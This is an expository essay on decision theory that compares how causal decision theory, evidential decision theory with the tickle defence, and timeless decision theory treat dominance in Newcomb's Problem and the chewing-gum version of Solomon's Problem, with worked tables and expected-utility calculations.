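# Why timeless decision theory does not always choose the dominant strategy, while causal decision theory and the tickle defence do

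## Dominance and the two problems that test it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. One of its simplest rules is to take the dominant option when there is one. An option is dominant if it turns out better than every alternative whatever the state of the world. The rule is appealing partly because the agent doesn't need probabilities to apply it. If wearing a hat leaves her better off in both rain and sunshine, she can decide to wear it without checking the forecast.

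Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should weigh her options by what they would cause. An agent who follows it always takes a dominant option when her choice cannot affect which state holds. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she instead weighs each option by how good it would be to learn that she had taken it. This seems to lead her away from the dominant option in some of these cases. Some defenders of EDT deny this. Their argument, the "tickle defence", is that an agent who notices her own inclinations already has whatever news her act would bring, so EDT agrees with CDT.

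Timeless decision theory (TDT) fits neither pattern. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of the abstract computation that her decision process carries out. An agent who follows TDT takes the dominant option in one well-known problem and rejects it in another, although her choice has no physical effect on the state in either. Many philosophers regard the two as versions of the same problem, so this combination looks odd at first.

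### States, partitions and Newcomb's Problem

A decision problem consists of the agent's options, the possible states, and the outcome of each option in each state. A state is a way the world might be that matters to the outcome. The states form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them holds. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, add that every state must be compatible with every option, and they define the states in enough detail that an option and a state together determine the outcome.

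crazy88, a co-author of the *Decision Theory FAQ*, borrows a small example from a textbook. Jane is ordering dinner at a restaurant she knows nothing about. Monkfish would be wonderful from a good chef and terrible from a bad one, a hamburger would be edible from either, and skipping the main course would leave her hungry. The hamburger dominates going hungry, since it is better whoever is in the kitchen. It is still not a dominant option, because a good chef's monkfish would beat it.

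Ordering the hamburger strictly dominates going hungry because it is better in every state. An option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If a bad chef's hamburger were just as bad as going hungry, ordering the hamburger would only weakly dominate going hungry, and Jane would have no reason to order it if she were certain that the chef was bad. The two problems that divide the theories both involve strict dominance.

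The more famous of the two is Newcomb's Problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) credits that essay with introducing the puzzle to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would one-box. The predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box.

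| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it strictly dominates one-boxing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with an agent whose friend knows what is in the opaque box. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so she can follow the advice without hearing it, or even without having such a friend.

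But almost everyone who took only one box has gone home with a million dollars, while almost everyone who took both has gone home with a thousand.

### Why dominance needs a condition

The rule of taking dominant options is false without some restriction, and Spencer and Wells note that one-boxers and two-boxers agree on this. In their counterexample, adapted from the philosopher James Joyce, a moviegoer has just parked her car. An extortionist offers to leave her windshield alone for $10 and promises to smash it if she does not pay. She has excellent reason to believe the extortionist, and a new windshield costs $1,000.

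| | Windshield broken | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,010 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$1,000 | $0 |

Refusing saves $10 in both columns, so it is the dominant option, but it would be absurd to refuse. Comparing the two entries within a column is a mistake because it assumes the windshield would end up in the same condition whether or not the moviegoer pays. Suppose she refuses and returns to a broken windshield, which costs her $1,000. The entry for paying in that column is −$1,010, so refusing appears to have saved her $10. But if she had paid, the windshield would have been intact and she would have lost only $10.

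The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a milder example of the same error. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

So the states have to be independent of the choice, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines three kinds of independence. A state S is logically independent of an option A if every combination of S or not-S with A or not-A is possible. It is probabilistically independent if learning that the agent took A would not change the probability of S (P(S | A) = P(S)). It is causally independent if A has no influence on whether S holds. The condition of the windshield is only logically independent of the choice, which shows that logical independence is too weak to justify dominance reasoning.

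In everyday cases the other two tests give the same answer, because an act that influences a state usually changes its probability as well. Nozick's essay showed that they can give different answers. In a case of his that Schmidtz and Wright retell, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease genetically linked to a leaning towards academic life, and Tom did not have the disease. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete. Choosing athletics would be some evidence that he was Tom's son and safe from the disease, but it could not make him Tom's son, and Nozick thought it would be wild to pick a career on those grounds. Joe's parentage is probabilistically dependent on his choice but causally independent of it, and Nozick thought the causal fact was what mattered.

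Nozick expressed a reservation about this case in a footnote. Joe's *preference* for the academic life seems to be as good a sign of the inherited tendency as his choice of it would be. If so, the choice adds no further evidence. The tickle defence relies on much the same idea.

Yudkowsky's statement of the dominance principle includes the causal condition. It says that an agent should prefer A to B if she prefers A to B both given X and given not-X, and her choice cannot causally affect X. Spencer and Wells's version, which they call causal dominance, also requires the agent to know that she has no influence over the state. One-boxing violates the principle, but paying the extortionist does not violate either version, since the moviegoer can affect her windshield.

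### The same boxes under another partition

Whether an option is dominant also depends on how the theorist divides up the states. In Newcomb's Problem, neither option is dominant if the states are defined by whether the predictor was right.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

These are the same four outcomes, rearranged. One-boxing is now better in the left column and two-boxing in the right, and neither dominates.

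Independence was meant to separate good partitions from bad ones, but in Newcomb's problem the states "full" and "empty" are causally independent of the agent's choice without being probabilistically independent of it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), whether the agent takes one box or both. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both, so the states are very far from probabilistically independent of her choice. They are still causally independent of it, because the contents were settled before she chose.

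Suppose the states are instead "correct" and "wrong". The prediction is 99% likely to be correct whichever option she takes, so these states are probabilistically independent of her choice, but they are not causally independent of it. If the million is already in the box, she makes the prediction correct by leaving the $1,000 and wrong by taking it.

| States | Can the choice affect them? | Does their probability vary with the choice? | Dominant option |
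|---|---|---|---|
| Box full / box empty | No | Yes | Two-boxing |
| Prediction correct / prediction wrong | Yes | No | None |

Much of the disagreement over Newcomb's Problem is about which of these partitions a person may use. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) objected that dominance arguments assume probabilistic independence, and that whether the box is full or empty is not probabilistically independent of the choice. A causal decision theorist will reply that it is causally independent of the choice, and that only causal independence matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partitioning the states into correct and wrong predictions does not save one-boxing, because dominance applies to a problem if it applies to any accurate representation of it. That settles the matter for someone who already accepts that causal independence is enough. A one-boxer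 who requires probabilistic independence could say that the table with full and empty boxes is accurate but still unfit for dominance reasoning, for the same reason that the windshield table is.

### Solomon's Problem

In some cases like Newcomb's Problem, hardly anyone wants to say that dominance requires probabilistic independence. If Newcomb's Problem were the only case of its kind, an evidential decision theorist could give that answer and need say no more.

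The best-known cases are called Solomon's Problem, after a story by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) about King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. Solomon knows that kings who do this often lose their thrones in revolts, but also that the act does not cause the revolts. Uncharismatic kings tend to send for other men's wives, and their sneaky, ignoble bearing tends to provoke revolts.

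Yudkowsky's version swaps the king for chewing gum. A study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A later study shows that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the death rates by gene:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

The gene makes people vulnerable to abscesses and also makes them inclined to chew. The gum itself is good for them: in a test tube, saliva from chewing kills the bacteria responsible. For carriers, chewing lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points, and for everyone else it lowers it by three. Chewing is therefore the dominant option, with the presence or absence of CGTA as the states, and no amount of chewing or abstaining will alter anybody's genes. (Yudkowsky's story begins with overall death rates of 90% for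 chewers and 10% for the rest. No mixture of carriers and non-carriers could produce those from the table, where the rate for chewers never rises above 89% and the rate for abstainers never falls below 11%.)

Chewing gum is still evidence of a higher risk of death. Suppose, using invented proportions that fit the story, that 90% of chewers carry the gene and only 10% of abstainers do. Among chewers the death rate would be 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%, or 80.9%. Among abstainers it would be 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11%, or 19.8%. A friend who heard that the agent had taken up gum would have good reason to worry about her, even though the gum protects her.

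Philosophers more often tell this story about smoking. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking does no harm. They value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, which match the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky prefers the gum version because smoking does cause cancer, and people find it hard to reason from a premise they know to be false.

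That worry has some substance, because doubt about what causes what is enough to undo the dominance argument. Schmidtz and Wright consider a smoker who is unsure whether smoking causes cancer or merely shares a genetic cause with it. They suggest taking "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking does not cause cancer" as the states. The smoker cannot affect which is true, but smoking is the better option only if it does not cause cancer, so neither option dominates. In Newcomb's Problem, they likewise think that an agent who is sure her choice has no effect on the opaque box should take both boxes, while one who cannot rule out an effect has reason to take only the opaque one. The standard versions of both problems remove this doubt by stipulating that the agent knows her choice has no effect on the box or on her genes.

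### The two formulas

EDT and CDT are both rules for maximising expected utility, which is an average of how good an option's possible outcomes are, each weighted by a probability. U(A & S) is the utility of taking option A in state S. The sums run over all states in the partition.

**EDT:** EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

**CDT:** EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A & S)

The EDT formula weights each state S by its probability given that the agent takes A. The CDT formula weights S by the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to take A, S would hold", which the arrow represents. When the agent knows that her choice cannot affect S, this conditional is true exactly when S is, so the weight is P(S) for every option. A dominant option therefore has the highest expected utility under CDT.

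Where acts do influence states, the two formulas usually agree, and both correct the student's mistake about the exam. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of such a student. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she did not, while failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not, so not studying is dominant. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, compared with 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

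In Newcomb's Problem they part. With a 99% accurate predictor, and counting a dollar as a unit of utility, the EDT figures are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The predictor could be much less accurate than this and one-boxing would still have the higher expected payoff. Schmidtz and Wright calculate that at 90% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The two options break even at 50.05% accuracy. CDT's calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy, only the agent's overall confidence that the box is full. If that confidence is one half, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

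The gum case follows the same pattern. With the invented proportions above, an agent who uses the EDT formula calculates an 80.9% chance of death if she chews and 19.8% if she abstains, so she abstains. An agent who uses the CDT formula assigns the gene the same probability whether or not she chews. If that probability is one half, she calculates a 48.5% chance of death if she chews and 55% if she abstains, so she chews.

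*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also explains the contrast in terms of partitions. Both theories can use the formula Σ P(S) × U(A & S) if the states are independent of the options, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence. In Newcomb's Problem, the evidential theorist must therefore use the table of correct and wrong predictions, which yields 990,000 and 11,000 again, while the causal theorist must use the table of full and empty boxes. Each side thinks the other has repeated the student's error of using states that are not independent of the options.

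That simple formula comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, points out that it entails not only dominance but also Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same outcome in some state, changing that shared outcome should not change the agent's preference between them. Take a lottery with 100 tickets. Gamble A pays $1 million whatever the draw. Gamble B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. If both gambles are changed to pay nothing on tickets 12 to 100, someone who preferred A to B should still prefer A, because the two gambles have the same payoff on those tickets both before and after the change. Many people switch to B, and the economist Maurice Allais thought they were right to.

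The sure-thing principle holds in Savage's theory because a shared outcome adds the same amount to both options' expected utilities and so cancels out. Under EDT, this cancellation requires P(S | A) to be the same for both options. When the probability of a state varies with the choice, the principle can fail, as dominance can.

Some two-boxers also reject causal dominance, including Spencer and Wells, who think the usual argument for two-boxing rests on a false principle. In one of their cases, an agent must choose one of two opaque boxes or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who likes to thwart people has put $100 in the boxes. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put the whole $100 in the other, and if he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each. On the CDT formula, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least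 one of them is worth $50 or more and beats the envelope. But an agent who takes a box will very probably find it empty, and Spencer and Wells hold that she is rationally required to take the $40. They then turn cases like this into counterexamples to causal dominance itself, and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

### Nozick's challenge

Newcomb's Problem and Solomon's Problem look alike. In each, something the agent can't physically affect has already settled the large stake, and she can only take or leave a small, certain benefit, though taking it is bad news about the large stake. Gibbard and Harper wrote in passing that the two problems have the same structure, and they argued that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky holds that she can take one box in Newcomb's Problem and still chew gum in his version of Solomon's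 Problem.

| | Newcomb's Problem | Solomon's Problem |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes (dominant) | Chew (dominant) |
| EDT without the tickle defence | Take one box | Don't chew |
| EDT with the tickle defence | Take both boxes (dominant) | Chew (dominant) |
| TDT | Take one box | Chew (dominant) |

Nozick saw in 1969 that someone might want the combination in the last row. He believed that one should take both boxes, but he doubted that his arguments would persuade people who disagreed, and he suspected that a proper solution would have to go much deeper. One-boxers refuse the dominant option in Newcomb's Problem, but nearly everyone agrees that the agent should take it in cases like Joe's disease or the gum. So Nozick asked one-boxers what difference between the problems makes it right to follow the dominance principle in one and not in the other.

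In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Nozick also warned his fellow two-boxers that one-boxers' failure to name a difference between Newcomb's Problem and the other cases does not show that they should take both boxes. His reason was that it is "not as clear" in Newcomb's Problem as in the other cases that the dominant option is right. Two-boxers who argue from the clear case to the unclear one therefore have to explain why only one of two supposedly identical problems seems clear.

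## Why causal decision theory always takes the dominant option

If an agent knows that she cannot affect which state obtains, then under CDT a dominant option has the highest expected utility whatever probabilities she gives the states. Two-boxers can cite this result, which covers both Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum problem.

### The proof

Suppose option A strictly dominates option B, and the agent knows that she cannot affect which of the states holds.

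1. Under CDT, the weight on a state S in A's expected utility is P(A □→ S), the probability that S would hold if she took A.
2. She knows that her choice makes no difference to S, so P(A □→ S) = P(S) = P(B □→ S).
3. Subtracting one expected utility from the other gives EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(S) × [U(A & S) − U(B & S)].
4. Every bracket is positive, because A is better in every state. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive, and none is negative. The sum is therefore positive, and A has the higher expected utility.

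A dominant option beats every alternative in this way, so it alone comes out on top.

The proof fails for EDT at step 2 because P(S | A) and P(S | B) can differ, as they do in both problems.

Under weak dominance some of the brackets are zero, so the sum is positive only if the agent gives some probability to a state in which A is strictly better. If she gives those states no probability, the two options tie and CDT permits either, as with Jane's hamburger when she is certain that the chef is bad. A weakly dominated option can therefore tie with the option that dominates it, but it can't rank above it.

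The result doesn't apply when no option dominates. In Death in Damascus, for instance, a man must choose between two cities, and Death has probably gone to wait for him in whichever one he picks.

### Newcomb's Problem and the gum

Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. With a dollar as the unit of utility, the CDT figures are:

- one-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q
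- two-boxing: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever probability q the agent assigns to the opaque box being full. That probability may well change while she deliberates. If she notices that she is about to take both boxes, she will become nearly sure that the opaque box is empty. But this lowers the expected payoff of both options by the same amount, so she has no reason to change her mind.

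The gum case needs one more step, because the gene does not settle whether the agent dies. It only settles how likely she is to die if she chews and if she doesn't. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a version of CDT that handles this by averaging twice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The agent first works out an option's expected utility within each state she cannot influence, and then averages across those states. If p is her probability that she carries CGTA, her risk of death is:

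- chewing: 0.89p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.81p
- not chewing: 0.99p + 0.11(1 − p) = 0.11 + 0.88p

If half the population carries the gene and she has no other information, p is 0.5, which gives the earlier figures of 48.5% with gum and 55% without. The advantage here depends on p, but it is always at least three percentage points.

### Where the fixed weights come from

The proof depends on the equality in step 2, which causal decision theorists have explained in more than one way. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. They build their theory on propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen", which they call counterfactuals.

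The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probabilities of such conditionals in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. On Stalnaker's account, such a conditional is true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half does. Suppose the opaque box is empty and the agent is about to take both boxes. In the nearest world where she takes only the opaque box, the predictor made the same forecast yesterday, so the box is still empty. "If I took one box, it would be full" is therefore false.

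People can also take that sentence to mean that if she took one box, she would have to be the one-boxing type, so the predictor would have foreseen it and filled the box. Causal decision theorists exclude this reading, which philosophers call backtracking because it goes from the act back to its causes and then forward to their other effects.

When the counterfactuals are read as causal decision theorists read them, the answer no longer depends on how the theorist divides up the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the formula to the table of correct and wrong predictions, where neither option is dominant. If the agent were to take one box, the prediction would be correct only if the predictor had forecast one-boxing, which has probability q. If she were to take both, that forecast would be wrong. One-boxing is therefore worth q × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 −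 q) × 1,000 + q × 1,001,000, as before.

Counterfactuals cause trouble when the outcome is a matter of chance. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. The probabilities of the two conditionals then don't add up to 1. Lewis avoided this in 1981 by putting the causal facts into the states. His states are "dependency hypotheses", each of which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. His formula is EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A), where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. The weights P(K) are not conditional on the act, so they are the same for every option.

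In Newcomb's Problem, the dependency hypotheses correspond to the columns for the full and the empty box. The moviegoer's windshield works out differently, because how its condition depends on her payment is now part of the state:

| | He will smash it unless she pays | He is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$1,000 | $0 |

Refusing is no longer dominant, because it is better only if the extortionist is bluffing. The moviegoer should pay if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that he isn't bluffing.

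The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a third method, causal diagrams, which Yudkowsky uses to restate the standard analyses of both problems. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects. A simple diagram for Newcomb's Problem has arrows from the agent's disposition to her choice and to the prediction, and an arrow from the prediction to the contents of the box. No arrow connects her choice to the contents, so the two are correlated only because both depend on her disposition.

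An observer who learns that the agent took one box can reason back along the arrow to her disposition and then forward to the prediction. To work out what an action would *do*, Pearl instead deletes every arrow that leads into the action, sets the action to a chosen value, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Without the arrow from disposition to choice, the choice carries no information about the disposition, and so none about the prediction.

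Suppose half of all agents have a one-boxing disposition, everyone acts on their disposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Among agents observed to take one box, 99% have a full box. If an experimenter set everyone's choice to one-boxing, half would have a full box (0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1%), and the same would be true if the experimenter set it to two-boxing. The gum case works the same way, supposing half the population chews and the proportions of carriers are as before.

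| | Probability given the observed act | Probability after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Box full, one-boxing | 99% | 50% |
| Box full, two-boxing | 1% | 50% |
| Gene present, chewing | 90% | 50% |
| Gene present, not chewing | 10% | 50% |

A randomised trial makes the same cut in practice. If doctors decided by coin toss who chewed gum, about half of the chewers and half of the non-chewers would carry the gene, and fewer chewers than non-chewers would die. The arrow from gum to abscesses would remain, since Pearl deletes only the arrows that lead into the action. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes the procedure without diagrams. The agent imagines the world as it is up to the moment she acts, changes only the act, and lets time run forward from there.

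Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls that as a young adherent of the theory he thought this played down their differences, and wrote a paper against it. The versions of the theory agree about Newcomb's Problem. But Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that counterfactuals sometimes fail to track causal relations, and that this is a problem for Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence. If that is right, their version of the proof covers states that *would* be the same whatever the agent did, and these may not always be the states she has no causal influence over.

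### The argument for two-boxing, premise by premise

One-boxers usually reject the CDT formula, so a two-boxer who cites it will not persuade them. The dominance argument is popular because it does without expected utility altogether:

1. The opaque box is either full or empty.
2. The agent knows that she has no causal influence over which it is.
3. If it is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one.
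4. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking one.
5. So two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing.
6. It is never rational to choose a causally dominated option.
7. So she is rationally required to take both boxes.

The first four lines come from the story, and the fifth follows from them. A one-boxer has to reject line 6, perhaps on the grounds that causal influence is the wrong kind of dependence to consider. Making the predictor infallible does not help her, although some people think it reduces the choice to one between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

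Line 6 is persuasive because an agent who knows that one option causally dominates another also knows that she would get more by taking it. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT on his blog, thinks this is the simplest argument for two-boxing. His principle is that an agent should never choose an act she knows would make her worse off than some alternative she can identify.

### Spencer and Wells against causal dominance

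Spencer and Wells accept line 7 and reject line 6. In one of their counterexamples, a firefighter must enter a burning building by one of three doors. She calculates the expected utility of each door from her beliefs about where the residents are, and writes the results on a card, which she then loses. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which, and everyone inside will die if she stops to recalculate. She should clearly take the middle door. Spencer and Wells hold that she should do so even if, unknown to her, the right-hand door causally dominates the other two, because she is in no position to know that it does.

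A defender of line 6 could reply that decision theory is about ideal agents, who have no trouble with arithmetic. Another of Spencer and Wells's cases, the Semi-Frustrater, addresses this reply. An agent can press a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that colour. A predictor who wants to frustrate her has put $100 in the box he expects her not to choose and nothing in the other. She gets a $5 bonus for using her right hand. The predictor has scanned only half of her brain, so he is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

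| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Whichever button she presses, she would get $5 more by pressing it with her right hand, so each left-handed option is causally dominated. Yet if she uses her right hand, she has only a 10% chance of the $100, and her expected payoff is 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15. If she uses her left hand, she has a 50% chance of the $100, and her expected payoff is $50. Spencer and Wells say that she is rationally required to use her left hand.

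This looks a lot like an argument for one-boxing, as they acknowledge. Part of their answer is that right-handers and left-handers all choose in rooms that contain the same $105, while one-boxers almost always choose in rooms with a million dollars and two-boxers almost never do. The larger part is that in Newcomb's Problem, the agent can be sure both that she will take both boxes and that this is the better option. In the Semi-Frustrater, as soon as she is confident that she will press the white button right-handed, she has reason to think that the money is in the black box.

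Their replacement for line 6 uses this difference. The "actual value" of an option is the value of the outcome that would in fact result from it. An agent usually can't tell which option has the most actual value, which is why she needs probabilities. Spencer and Wells hold that if she can know which option does, and could still know it on the supposition that she takes that option, she is rationally required to take it. They call this the guiding rule of actual value. An agent in Newcomb's Problem doesn't know whether two-boxing will bring her $1,000 or $1,001,000, but she knows it will bring her more than one-boxing would. She would still know this on the supposition that she two-boxes, so the rule requires her to take both boxes.

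The clause about supposing is there because of cases like this one. An agent must choose one of four boxes in a row. The two in the middle are transparent and hold $9 each. The two at the ends are opaque, and one holds $10 while the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 at the right-hand end if he expected her to choose one of the two boxes on the left, and at the left-hand end if he expected her to choose one of the two on the right. She believes that she will take the $9 on the left, so she can work out that the $10 is at the right-hand end. But choosing that box would be evidence that the predictor had put the $10 at the other end. Spencer and Wells think she should take one of the $9 boxes, even if she knows at the outset where the $10 is.

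Line 6 forbids every dominated option, and the Semi-Frustrater is a counterexample to that. But none of the four options in that case causally dominates all the others, so it is not a counterexample to the narrower rule that one must take an option that does. Spencer and Wells say that this narrower rule has no counterexamples for ideal agents. Only someone like the firefighter, who cannot tell which option dominates the rest, may ignore it. The narrower rule applies to two-boxing, which dominates the only other option.

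A one-boxer can resist this argument by denying that an agent ideally ought to maximise actual value. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, suggested to Spencer and Wells that she ought instead to maximise the value she would expect an option to have if she knew every fact that is *evidentially* independent of her choice. They reply with their case of the two boxes and the $40 envelope. Suppose the whole $100 is in box A. Ahmed's proposal implies that the agent objectively ought to take the envelope, but they find it obvious that she objectively ought to take box A. I expect a determined one-boxer to be less sure of this than they are, since their judgement relies on the same causal way of comparing options that she rejects in Newcomb's Problem.

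Schwarz, who defends CDT, is unimpressed by the alleged counterexamples to it. In his blog posts he has assumed that an option is permissible only if it is ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. When no option is ratifiable, he says, the agent should settle into a state of indecision in which no option looks better than staying undecided. An agent in the Semi-Frustrater who is evenly torn between the two right-handed presses gives each box a 50% chance of holding the $100. Under CDT, a right-handed press is then worth $55 to her and a left-handed one $50, so she has no reason to switch hands. Schwarz admits that some problems have no stable state of indecision, and he is not sure what to say about them.

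Spencer and Wells argue that an option should not have to be ratifiable, even when a ratifiable option is available. They borrow a case from Skyrms in which an agent chooses one of three shells, J, K and L. If a reliable predictor predicted that she would choose J, there is $1 under J and nothing under the others. If he predicted K, there is $9 under K, $10 under L and nothing under J. If he predicted L, the amounts under K and L are swapped. Only J is ratifiable. But an agent who is confident that she won't choose J thinks it is by far the worst shell, and it would be strange to require her to choose it.

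More recent work has not settled the matter. *Tournament Decision Theory* proposes a theory meant to keep the causal view's dominance reasoning while avoiding the counterexamples. Others defend CDT as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bacon (2022), who shows that only an agent who follows CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, and Nielsen (2024), who shows that only CDT respects the value of information. Bacon's result is unlikely to persuade Spencer and Wells. They already agree that CDT maximises that expectation, but they object that in cases like the Semi-Frustrater the expectation shifts as soon as the agent makes up her mind.

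Spencer and Wells's rule about actual value doesn't extend directly to the gum case. Someone who chews may die anyway and someone who abstains may live, so an agent cannot know that chewing will turn out better for her. But they have a parallel rule for expected utility. She must take the option that maximises expected utility, as CDT defines it, whenever she can know which option that is and would still know this on the supposition that she takes it. She knows that gum lowers her risk whether or not she has the gene, and finding herself about to chew would not change that, so by this rule she should chew.

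## How the tickle defence leads evidential decision theory to the dominant option

The proof for CDT fails under EDT because the weight on a state can vary with the option. Supporters of the tickle defence keep the EDT formula but argue that a thoughtful agent learns so much about herself before she acts that acting would give her no further evidence about the state. If so, each state has the same weight under every option, and she takes the dominant option.

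### The gum case with an urge

Suppose CGTA makes people chew by giving them an urge for gum. Half the population carries the gene. The urge affects 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else. Of the people who feel it, 90% chew gum, and so do 10% of the people who don't. The gene has no other effect on who chews. (These figures are as invented as the earlier ones, and they make chewing a slightly weaker sign of the gene.) In a town of 1,000 people, this many in each group carry CGTA:

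| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 405 of 450 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Don't feel the urge | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Everyone | 410 of 500 (82%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

An agent who has never asked herself whether she wants gum can only use the bottom row. With the death rates from Yudkowsky's story, her EDT calculation gives these risks of death:

- chewing: 0.82 × 89% + 0.18 × 8% = 74.4%
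- not chewing: 0.18 × 99% + 0.82 × 11% = 26.8%

So she abstains, even though she knows that gum protects people and the death rates in her calculation include that benefit. The benefit is only a few percentage points, while her probability of having the gene is 64 points higher if she chews.

Now suppose she notices that she would love some gum. She belongs in the top row, where 90% of people carry the gene whether they chew or not. Her risks become:

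- chewing: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- not chewing: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11% = 90.2%

The urge is terrible news, since her overall risk was about 51% before she noticed it. But giving up gum won't change what she has already learned from the urge, so she should chew.

An agent who looks for an urge and finds none should also chew, because her risk is 16.1% with gum and 19.8% without. She can work out before looking that she will prefer gum whatever she finds, but her EDT calculation still favours abstaining until she looks, so the defence helps only an agent who looks. Chewers die more often than abstainers in the town as a whole, but less often both among people with the urge and among people without it, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

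### The proof

Let T be a full statement of what the agent has noticed about herself. T "screens off" her act from the state if, once she knows T, learning of her act would not change the probability of the state. Formally, P(S | X & T) = P(S | T) for every option X and every state S. Suppose that T screens off her act and that option A strictly dominates option B.

1. The agent knows T, so under EDT the weight on a state S in A's expected utility is P(S | A & T).
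2. T screens off her act from the state, so this weight equals P(S | T). The same is true for B.

The rest of the proof is the same as for CDT, with P(S | T) in place of P(S), and it shows that A has the higher expected utility. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the gum case, so it applies to Newcomb's Problem too. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates it with an agent who feels a literal tickle in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Either way, she knows what is in the opaque box, so she takes both boxes.

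The defence also works when the tickle is less informative. Suppose the predictor's only evidence was a leaning towards one-boxing that he detected yesterday. The agent notices the same leaning and concludes that the opaque box is 90% likely to be full, whatever she does now. Her expected payoff is then $900,000 from one-boxing and $901,000 from two-boxing.

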